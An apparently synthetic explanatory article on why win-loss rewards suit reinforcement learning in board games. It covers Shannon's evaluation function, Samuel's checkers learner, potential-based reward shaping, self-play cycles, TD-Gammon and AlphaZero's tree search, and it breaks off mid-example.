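# Why win-loss objectives made board games tractable for reinforcement learning

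## Rewards, self-play and hand-weighted evaluation in game programs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a number, the reward, that rates what it has done. Because the reward does not show which action would have been correct, the agent has to try different actions and shift towards those that lead to higher rewards.

Researchers have developed reinforcement learning methods on board games since the 1950s because board games have exact rules and end in an undisputed result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. It started from random play, and its only outside feedback was the result of each game it played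 against itself. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, instead trained on a reward made up of about twenty terms that people had weighted by hand, although a Dota 2 match has an equally clear winner.

### A chess position in the terms of reinforcement learning

In one simple chess endgame, White has a king on g1 and pawns on c3, d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on a7, b7, c5, f7 and g7. (The letters name the columns from White's left to right, and the numbers name the rows, starting from White's side.) It is White's turn, and two moves look interesting. The pawn on d4 can capture the pawn on c5 or advance to d5.

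The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For chess, Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects en passant captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a long enough run without either ends in a draw. An *action* is a legal move. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, today usually a neural network. It may involve chance; for example, a policy could capture on c5 with 70% probability and advance instead with 30%.

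The *reward* is the number that the agent receives from its task and is trained to maximise in total. Under a *win-loss reward*, a player gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and 0 after every move that does not end the game. Capturing a pawn therefore earns no reward in itself. The win-loss reward is a *sparse reward*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step.

Adding up the rewards from some moment to the end of the game gives the *return*. If White delivers checkmate on the thirty-first move from here, the return is +1. It would also be +1 if the mate came on the tenth move. Many systems make a distinction between the two by *discounting*, that is, by shrinking later rewards with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

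G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next move, R₂ the reward after the move following that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the mate on the tenth move is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and the mate on the thirty-first is worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. With γ = 1, both are worth 1.

A *value function* predicts the return from a position. Suppose that White, following its present policy, would win from our endgame half the time, draw 30% of the time and lose 20%. Without discounting, the value of the position is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Under a stronger policy, the same position would have a different value. The reward comes from the rules of the game, while the value is an estimate and can be wrong. However, the agent can use this estimate at every move, even when the reward is still zero. An agent that estimates a value of 0.4 after the capture and 0.2 after the advance has a reason to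 capture, though neither move earns a reward.

Those estimates are hard to get. Say White captures on c5 and wins thirty moves later. The capture may have won the game, or it may have been a mistake that Black failed to punish. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is the problem of *credit assignment*. *Samuel's Checkers Program*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page on early game programs, introduces the problem through the difficulty of telling which moves in a won or lost game deserve the reward or the punishment.

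Chess is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning one side's gain equals the other side's loss, so when White receives +1, Black receives −1. This makes it convenient for *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. One program can play both colours of our endgame, and the single result provides a reward for each side.

### Scoring positions by hand

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chose chess for a computer program because its legal moves and ultimate goal, checkmate, were sharply defined. He also observed that, because chess has no element of chance and hides nothing from either player, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. A function f(P) that gave these outcomes the values +1, −1 and 0 would let a program play perfectly by looking just one move ahead. Such a function is known for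 some games. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes, written in binary, shows who is winning.

In principle, one could find the value of a chess position by working backwards from every possible ending. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves per side gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

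So he proposed an approximation, an *evaluation function*, which scores a position before the game is over:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D is doubled pawns (two on one column), S is backward pawns (left behind their neighbours), and I is isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring column). M is mobility, for example the number of legal moves. The king's 200 is an artificial way to account for checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would work. The piece values were common chess lore. Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration.

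The simplest program applies the formula to the position after each of its legal moves and plays the move with the highest score. A better program assumes that the opponent will answer each move with the reply that gives the lowest score, and it chooses the move for which that lowest score is highest. This is the *minimax* rule. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves, whose scores after Black's best replies are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the score is meaningless because White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures.

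The endgame above shows how much can depend on one of the rough estimates. Material is level, five pawns each. If White captures on c5, White is a pawn up, but both of its remaining pawns on that side stand on the c-column with no neighbours. Counting each of them once as doubled and once as isolated gives four defects. If White advances to d5 instead, material stays level and neither side has a defect. Leaving mobility out, the scores are:

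| White's move | Pawn balance | White's pawn defects | Score at 0.5 per defect | Score at 0.2 per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on c5 | +1 | 4 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Advance to d5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program chooses the advance at Shannon's weight, but lowering the weight to 0.2 makes it take the pawn instead, even though the position is the same. Neither weight is based on knowledge of which move is better.

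Looking further ahead can repair some of these errors, since the consequences of a poor pawn structure may turn up within the search, and for decades programmers improved both the search and the formula. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, finds the same pairing of a search function with an evaluation function in Alan Turing's early proposal for computer chess and in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was still the design of Stockfish 8, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Silver and colleagues write its evaluation of a position *s* as

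v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw

where φ(s) is a list of numerical features of the position and *w* is a list of weights. The notation means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. Shannon's formula has the same form, with ΔK as one feature and 200 as its weight. Stockfish had far more features, among them king safety, trapped pieces, the possession of both bishops, and separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame. Its developers set the weights by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. The search then applied the result to about 70 million positions a second.

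The weights in Shannon's machine and Stockfish are part of their evaluation functions, which take the place of the value function that a learning agent would have to acquire from experience. The weights are not rewards, and neither program learned from a reward while it played.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program at IBM was an early attempt to have the machine find the weights. It also combined look-ahead with a weighted sum of features, but it adjusted most of the weights, and even the selection of features, itself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

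Samuel held that a suitable learning task needs a definite final goal and at least one intermediate goal whose direction is known. In checkers, the final goal is to leave the opponent without a move, and the intermediate goal is to have more pieces. He computed the piece advantage separately, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and did not let the program alter this term. Its sign was in effect part of the program's instructions. If the sign had been reversed, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away.

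The remaining weights changed during play. The program kept 16 of 38 listed features in use. After each of its moves, it compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score that look-ahead produced slightly later in the game. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had presumably been too low, so the program increased the weights of features that had counted in the position's favour and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. The principle that a good estimate should agree with a better-informed later one is sound, and modern methods use it too.

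But estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a formula gives every checkers position a score of 7, the earlier and later scores always match, so the program finds no error and changes no weights, even though the formula is useless for choosing a move. A reward at the end of the game rules this out, because the estimate for the last position has to match the actual result, the estimate for the position before has to match that one, and so on back towards the opening. Samuel's rule for changing weights did not tie any estimate to the game's result. The large fixed weight on piece advantage made a constant score less likely, but the adjustable weights could still combine to cancel its effect.

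Results did enter the procedure in a cruder way. In self-play one copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights while another, Beta, kept its formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha had failed in this way, usually three times, the program set its largest adjustable weight to zero and carried on from there. The result thus served to accept or reject a whole formula, and the individual scores never had to predict it. (The University of Texas at Austin page has wins and losses rewarding and punishing the weights directly, which is simpler than what the 1959 paper describes.)

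In early tests, the weights in Samuel's program were unstable. Over 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program also got worse during some long stretches of self-play. Samuel attributed this to the program getting stuck on a minor peak, a formula that no small change would improve. It may equally have drifted towards self-consistent formulas that had little to do with winning, which would produce much the same symptoms. Even so, it played almost as well as a better-than-average player.

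Another version of the program, which memorised positions along with their scores, could fail to finish a game when it had two kings against one. Nearly every line of play from there leads to a win, so the stored scores were all equally good. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every move of look-ahead it had passed through, which is effectively discounting. The program then chose quicker wins and slower losses.

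### One number per game

A win-loss reward gives training the fixed target that Samuel's weight adjustments lacked, and nobody has to decide what a pawn is worth. AlphaZero's training scores each final position as −1, 0 or +1 according to the rules of the game, and a neural network learns to predict that score from earlier positions. These predictions replace hand-set values such as 9 points for a queen or a 0.5-point penalty for an isolated pawn.

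A win-loss reward, however, gives the agent very little information. By Shannon's figures, a chess player makes about forty choices in a game, each among about thirty moves, and learns only at the end whether the result is a win, a loss or a draw. That result carries at most log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information. If both sides play badly in our endgame, the +1 at the end follows good and bad moves alike. It is puzzling that this signal was enough for superhuman chess, when OpenAI Five used about twenty reward terms for Dota 2, which has an equally clear winner.

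The obvious remedy is a *shaped reward*, which adds payments for intermediate events so that the agent learns faster. In chess one might pay 1 for each captured pawn. This puts the hand-set weights back, and in a more dangerous place. A bad weight in an evaluation function can lead to a bad move, and a deeper search may correct it. A bad weight in the reward changes what the agent is training to achieve. If a pawn earns as much as the game, an agent that takes two pawns and then loses has a total of 2 − 1 = +1, the same as one that wins without capturing any. More training will make it better at collecting pawns. (There is a restricted form, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged.)

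It is easy to run together several things when calling a reward good or bad, and three questions keep them apart:

- **Does the reward state the right goal?** For competitive chess the win-loss reward does so by definition, since the rules say what winning is. Piece advantage in checkers does not, however closely it goes along with winning.
- **Can an agent learn from it?** This depends on the agent, its opponents and the amount of experience as well as on the reward. Piece advantage changes many times in a game and gives plenty of feedback. A win-loss reward may be exactly right and still teach nothing to an agent that loses every game, because all its moves then lead to the same −1.
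- **Does it cover everything people want?** Without discounting, a mate in ten moves and a mate in thirty-one earn the same +1, and so does a game too obscure for any human to learn from. A tournament player can ignore that. Somebody who wants a teacher or an entertaining opponent cannot, and for them a program that maximises its reward perfectly may still be the wrong program.

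## What theory says a win-loss reward settles and what it leaves open

Game theory shows that in a game like chess, the rules and the final results together determine the value of every earlier position. This is a strong reason to trust a win-loss reward, but there are much weaker guarantees that an agent can find those values by playing.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of four. Ann goes first, and whoever takes the last match wins. A win for Ann counts as +1 and a win for Ben as −1. *Backward induction* finds the value of the starting position by beginning with the positions closest to the end:

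| Matches left | To move | Results of the possible moves | Value for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Take it and win: +1 | +1 |
| 1 | Ben | Take it and win: −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Ann | Take two: +1. Take one: −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Ben | Take two: −1. Take one: +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Ben | Take one: +1. Take two: +1 | +1 |
| 4 | Ann | Take one: +1. Take two: −1 | +1 |

Ann always picks the largest number available and Ben the smallest. This is the minimax rule that Shannon's program applied to estimated scores, but here every number comes from an actual result. The last column gives the *minimax value*, the best result Ann can secure however well Ben plays. Ann should take one match, because Ben then loses whatever he does.

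The same procedure gives a value to every position in any two-player zero-sum game that must end and in which the players take turns and see everything. If the game uses dice, the procedure averages over the rolls. Chess is far too large to solve completely this way, but programmers have done the calculation for endgames. Silver and colleagues describe a table, computed backwards from the end of the game, that gives Stockfish the best move in every position with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven.

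Minimax values assume a perfect opponent. If Ann takes two matches, the position is worth −1 to her, but if Ben moves at random, he takes the remaining two only half the time, so her average result is 0. Similarly, two chess positions that are draws with correct play have the same minimax value, even if one is much harder to defend and a player who wants to win would rather give the opponent that one. A learning agent maximises its average result against the opponents it meets in training, so it is pushed towards minimax play only if those opponents learn to punish its mistakes.

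### Two outcomes need no weights, but a draw needs one

Suppose that a game ends only in a win or a loss, and that the reward is *a* for a win and *b* for a loss, with *a* greater than *b*. If a policy wins with probability *p*, its expected reward is

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

Since *a* − *b* is positive, the expected reward increases with *p*. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the one with the highest probability of winning, whether the rewards for a win and a loss are +1 and −1 or 100 and 99. If the reward also includes points for captured pieces, the values the designer chooses can change which policy has the highest expected reward.

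The argument holds only if every win counts the same, and discounting makes later wins count less. Take a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a discount factor of 0.99. An attack that mates on the tenth move with 80% probability and otherwise loses is worth 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.73. A slower plan that mates on the thirty-first move with 90% probability is worth 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67. The agent prefers the attack although it wins less often. Rewarding the margin of victory has a similar effect, since a player may then risk a safe narrow win for a chance at a large one.

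Draws bring back a free number. One can always rescale the rewards so that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, but a draw is then worth some number *d* in between, and the choice of *d* can decide which move is best. Say a player has two lines of play:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Scoring +1/0/−1 | Scoring 3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 1.40 |
| Line B | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.05 | 1.15 |

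The cautious line B is slightly better than line A when a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but A is clearly better when they score 3, 1 and 0. If both scorings are rescaled so that a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw *d*, A is worth 0.4 + 0.2*d* and B is worth 0.1 + 0.85*d*. B is therefore better when *d* is above 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. The first scoring makes *d* one half, and the second makes it one third. The second also stops the game from being zero-sum, because the players share 3 points after a decisive game and only 2 after a draw.

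Silver and colleagues had to decide how to value a draw when they moved from Go to chess. AlphaGo Zero, their earlier program, maximised its probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero maximises the expected result, with a draw halfway between a win and a loss. They also cut off chess and shogi training games that ran too long and counted them as draws. The value of a draw matters in chess, where AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 match games against Stockfish and many players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

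Still, this is one number, and the rules of a competition usually set it. With *k* different outcomes, a designer has *k* − 2 numbers to choose after fixing the values of the best and worst, and outside games there may be no rules that set them.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add to a reward. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

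F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a game of three moves, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This cancellation, called *telescoping*, happens in a game of any length. If every finished game has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where the game starts, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy is unchanged.

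The condition on finished games is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 for each captured pawn, takes two and loses the game. If the potential is its lead in pawns and there is no discounting, the two captures still earn 1 each, but the potential falls from 2 to 0 when the game ends, which subtracts 2. The agent's total is 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −1, the correct value for a loss. If the designer forgets the final deduction, the agent keeps its 2 points and ends the lost game on +1, as before.

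Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give an example of a bonus that lacks this structure. A bicycle has to travel along a row of positions to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1. The agent can always raise its total by making another round trip before finishing, so it never has a reason to finish. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 per position, a step back gives −4 and the round trip gives −2, the same as without a bonus.

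This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say that they rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away from it, and that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple test for bonuses in the undiscounted case, which is that they must add up to zero along any route that returns to its starting state. Potential-based bonuses pass this test because each one is the change in potential between two states, and the potential is the same at the start and end of such a route.

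Ng and colleagues proved that only potential-based bonuses are safe without further assumptions about the task. Other bonuses do not always cause harm, but a designer who uses one, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, needs some other reason to believe that the best policy is still the intended one.

The theorem also shows that a hand-weighted evaluation function is less risky when used as the potential. At any state, the potential lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking does not change. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under best play. On average, every best move would then earn 0 and every mistake would immediately earn a negative reward, so the credit assignment problem would disappear. Shannon's formula, suitably scaled, could serve as a rough substitute. If its penalty for isolated pawns were wrong, the agent might learn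 more slowly, but the best policy would stay the same.

The bonuses do little more than change the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates include the potential. The proof covers agents that learn a value for each action in each state.

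### Shaping when several agents learn

The best policy in a game depends on what the other players do, so the theorem has to be restated in terms of Nash equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, regardless of how many players receive it. With the other players' policies fixed, a player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The telescoping sum again subtracts the same amount from the return of each of that player's policies, so the player's best replies stay the same.

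A game can have several equilibria, and potential-based shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game for two cooperating agents. The first agent chooses between a safe payoff of 9 and a second stage, in which the agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 otherwise. Without shaping, the agents learned to earn the 10 in 72% of runs. Shaping that favoured matching actions raised this to 100%. Shaping that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0%. In that case, the agents settled on the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium, and never on mismatched actions.

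When the experimenters replaced the potentials with plain bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, failing to coordinate became the best thing to do, because the bonus outweighed the loss of 10. The misleading bonuses therefore changed the task itself, whereas the misleading potentials had only lowered the agents' score by 1 point out of 10.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it matters much less which one training reaches. It matters more for teams, because teammates can settle on habits that work well enough together but are worse than another combination.

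### How much one result can teach

If an agent has a probability *p* of winning and there are no draws, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a game between evenly matched players gives 1 bit of information, the most possible when the only outcomes are a win and a loss. If one player has a 90% chance of winning, the result gives 0.47 bits, and at 99% it gives only 0.08, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. Allowing draws raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits, but frequent draws can reduce the information. If 90% of games are drawn and each side wins 5%, a result gives about 0.57 bits.

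AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. At 1.6 bits each, the results provided at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. The program was also given the rules, and it got more information about good moves by using them to look ahead.

An agent may learn nothing if it never reaches the goal. Suppose a robot must make twenty left-or-right choices correctly to open a door, and is rewarded only when the door opens. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt returns 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one choice to another. A theorem about the best policy does not establish how long it will take to find that policy.

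The matchstick game avoids this difficulty because one player wins within four moves, even if Ann and Ben both move at random. Ann then wins 75% of the games in which she starts by taking one match and 50% of those in which she starts by taking two. So even in random play, Ann wins more often with the correct first move, and she needs no bonus for leaving three matches. Random play won't always favor the right move in a larger game, but a game that always ends with a winner will still produce wins and losses from the start of training.

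Self-play helps to keep those results informative. An agent that wins every game learns hardly more than one that loses every game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo model, which chess and Go players use for ratings. In this model the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in rating:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

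where D is the agent's rating minus its opponent's and α is a positive constant. The slope of this curve, αp(1 − p), measures how much a small improvement in rating raises the chance of winning. It is greatest in an even game, at 0.25α. At a winning probability of 99% it is only 0.0099α, about 25 times smaller, so a small improvement hardly affects the results.

An agent that plays against a current copy of itself faces an opponent of its own strength. If the two swap sides from game to game, each wins as often as it loses on average, even as they improve. The opponent gets harder as fast as the agent learns, so nobody has to design a series of exercises. An agent that plays alone, like the robot at the door, has no such opponent. An evenly matched opponent is also less useful in a game that two equally weak players usually draw.

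### Improvement that goes in circles

Even when every result is informative, an agent that beats its previous version may not have improved. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock can learn to beat itself by switching to paper, then beat paper with scissors and scissors with rock. After three successful rounds of training, it is back where it started. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on *transitivity*, the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. They prove that one can split any symmetric two-player zero-sum game into a transitive part, where ratings predict the results, and a cyclic part, where each player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others.

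Cycles often arise in games where players move simultaneously or hide information, but they also occur in board games where players take turns and hide nothing. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their proof, both players identify their strategies by the patterns of stones they place early on, while either side can still win. They then steer the game towards the result that a prearranged list gives for that pair of strategies. The list can contain any results, including a cycle. Even tic-tac-toe allows 47 strategies with any chosen set of results against one another.

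These strategies are strange and weak. Backward induction shows that Go also has a policy that no opponent can beat over a pair of games with the colours swapped. Rock-paper-scissors has no such policy without randomness, since each fixed choice loses to another. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with cycles widespread at middling skill and rarer towards the best play. Once an agent is skilled enough, learning to beat its rivals should therefore usually make it better. They report finding this shape in nine real games, but it remains a hypothesis about games in general, and it does not guarantee that a particular training run will get past the middling levels.

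A common precaution is to keep a collection of past opponents and require each new agent to beat all of them. If rock, paper and scissors are all in the collection, none of the three can qualify as the next agent, so it must come from outside the cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this method converges in an idealised game whose strategies form layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the layers below. The collection must be at least as large as the lowest layer represented in it. No computer could store a collection large enough for a layer containing Go's cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Self-play in Go therefore depends on the learning method avoiding most of these strategies, which the win-loss reward alone cannot ensure.

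## How self-play systems from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero learned from game results

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, made backgammon the first game in which a program came close to the best human players by learning from the results of games against itself. It started from random play. Like Samuel's checkers program, it compared successive predictions, but it also compared the last prediction of each game with the actual result.

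### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move their pieces in opposite directions along a track, and the first to take every piece off the board wins. Landing on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. A win before the loser has taken off any pieces is a *gammon* and counts double. Looking far ahead is impractical because 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves each, lead to several hundred positions after a single turn. A program therefore depends on how well it judges the current position.

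*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that takes in a backgammon position and estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which is a double win. Tesauro left out the triple win because it is so rare. The program plays both sides, scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best expected result.

The learning rule is a *temporal-difference* method, meaning that it corrects each prediction using later ones. After each move, it changes the network's weights *w* by

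wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions so far, from k = 1 to t. Yₜ is the prediction for position *t*, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives the direction in which to change the weights so as to raise the prediction for position *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a new error also corrects earlier predictions. At the end of the game, the actual result z takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

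Suppose that in a very short game the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.70 in turn, and White then wins, so that z = 1. The four errors are +0.05, −0.15, +0.30 and +0.30. Ignoring the small changes in the weights during the game, the total correction to the first prediction depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Correction to the first prediction, before multiplying by α |
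|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 − 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.0375 = 0.0875 |
| 1 | 0.05 − 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.50 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, as the potentials did in potential-based shaping, and the first prediction moves directly towards the result. With λ = 0, it moves only towards the next prediction, so the result takes many games to influence predictions in the opening. Either way, a single result at the end produces a correction at every move.

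Tesauro did not expect networks that started with random weights to learn much. Their first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. But within a few thousand games, the networks had learned to hit the opponent's pieces and to avoid leaving their own exposed. After 200,000 games, the best network given only the raw board position was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

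Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade, to the network's input for the versions of TD-Gammon that challenged the world's best players. He later added a shallow search, but he left the reward unchanged. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

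TD-Gammon also corrected some expert opinions. For 30 years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces higher. Some top players tried this successfully in tournaments, where slotting then virtually disappeared. A hand-weighted evaluation function based on the experts' view would have contained the same mistake.

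### The dispute over TD-Gammon's success

Tesauro attributed part of TD-Gammon's success to backgammon itself. The dice lead self-play into a wide range of positions, so a program is less likely to settle into a narrow style that works only against itself. Pieces move backwards only when hit, so even random players finish their games and produce a result to learn from. The chance of winning is easier to learn because a small change in position usually changes it only slightly. The network could also learn simple rules first, such as "exposed pieces are bad", which were enough to beat typical beginners, and learn the exceptions later.

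Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that backgammon and self-play had contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than temporal-difference learning had. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, they tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with *hill-climbing*, a much cruder method that keeps small random changes when they seem to help. Their champion network had 3,980 weights, all initially zero. In each round, they created a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, then had the two play pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed. If the challenger won clearly enough, at first by taking three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

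Each round of Pollack and Blair's method yields a yes or a no, at most 1 bit, so 100,000 rounds provided at most about 25 bits per weight. The method does not predict results or assign credit to individual moves. Even so, the network learned to win 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network reached about 45%. Pollack and Blair believed this matched Tesauro's 1992 networks, before he added the expert features.

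They also measured how long a backgammon game stays undecided. They took positions from each stage of games that their final network played against itself, and played out each one with 200 sequences of dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. In many other games, an early blunder makes the result nearly certain, and the loser learns very little from the remaining moves.

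A separate experiment showed the benefit of self-play by having the champion and challenger both play a third network instead of each other. Learning against a weak fixed opponent was fast at first and then slowed, while learning against a strong one was slow until the learner began to win. Using the current champion as the opponent worked better than any of these, as one would expect if even contests are the most informative.

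Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one closest in size to Pollack and Blair's won nearly 56% of its games, and a larger one won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% equaled 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he reached at most 41%.

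Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the pieces on each part of the board. Pubeval is also such a sum, so a network that captured how the value of one piece depends on the others should be able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, the weights also stayed so small that the network could do little more than add up its inputs.

His figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar strength, and show that temporal-difference learning made much better use of the same kind of result. They do not explain why hill-climbing learned anything at all, and Pollack and Blair's account of the game remains a plausible explanation. Pollack and Blair expected such a simple method to fail on most other tasks of this size, but they did not test it on another game, which would have made the role of backgammon clearer.

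### AlphaZero, one position at a time

Chess and Go lack most of backgammon's advantages. They have no dice, and an early mistake can decide the game. Under perfect play, the value of a position also jumps between a win, a draw and a loss instead of changing smoothly. Tesauro predicted that self-play in such games would need an artificial source of randomness, and that a simple sum over the pieces would be a much worse starting point for a network than in backgammon.

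DeepMind overcame these difficulties with deeper networks and *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a look-ahead method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on those that look best. AlphaZero generalizes AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described earlier in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Both programs use search to produce training targets as well as to choose moves. The earlier chess endgame, in which White can capture on c5 or advance to d5, illustrates how this works. All the numbers for it below are invented.

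The neural network takes in the position *s* and returns

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, **p** is a list of move probabilities, and *v* is a prediction of the result, on the scale from −1 to +1. Say the network gives the capture 50%, the advance 30% and a king move to f1 20%, and nothing to any other move. It predicts v = 0.10, a slight advantage for White.

The program then runs 800 simulations from this position. In each one, it repeatedly chooses the move with the highest

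Q + U, where U = C × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. The factor C is the same for all moves in the position. U favours moves that the network recommends and the search has not yet examined much. After 100 simulations, with C = 10, the figures could be:

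| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on c5 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Advance to d5 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| King to f1 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

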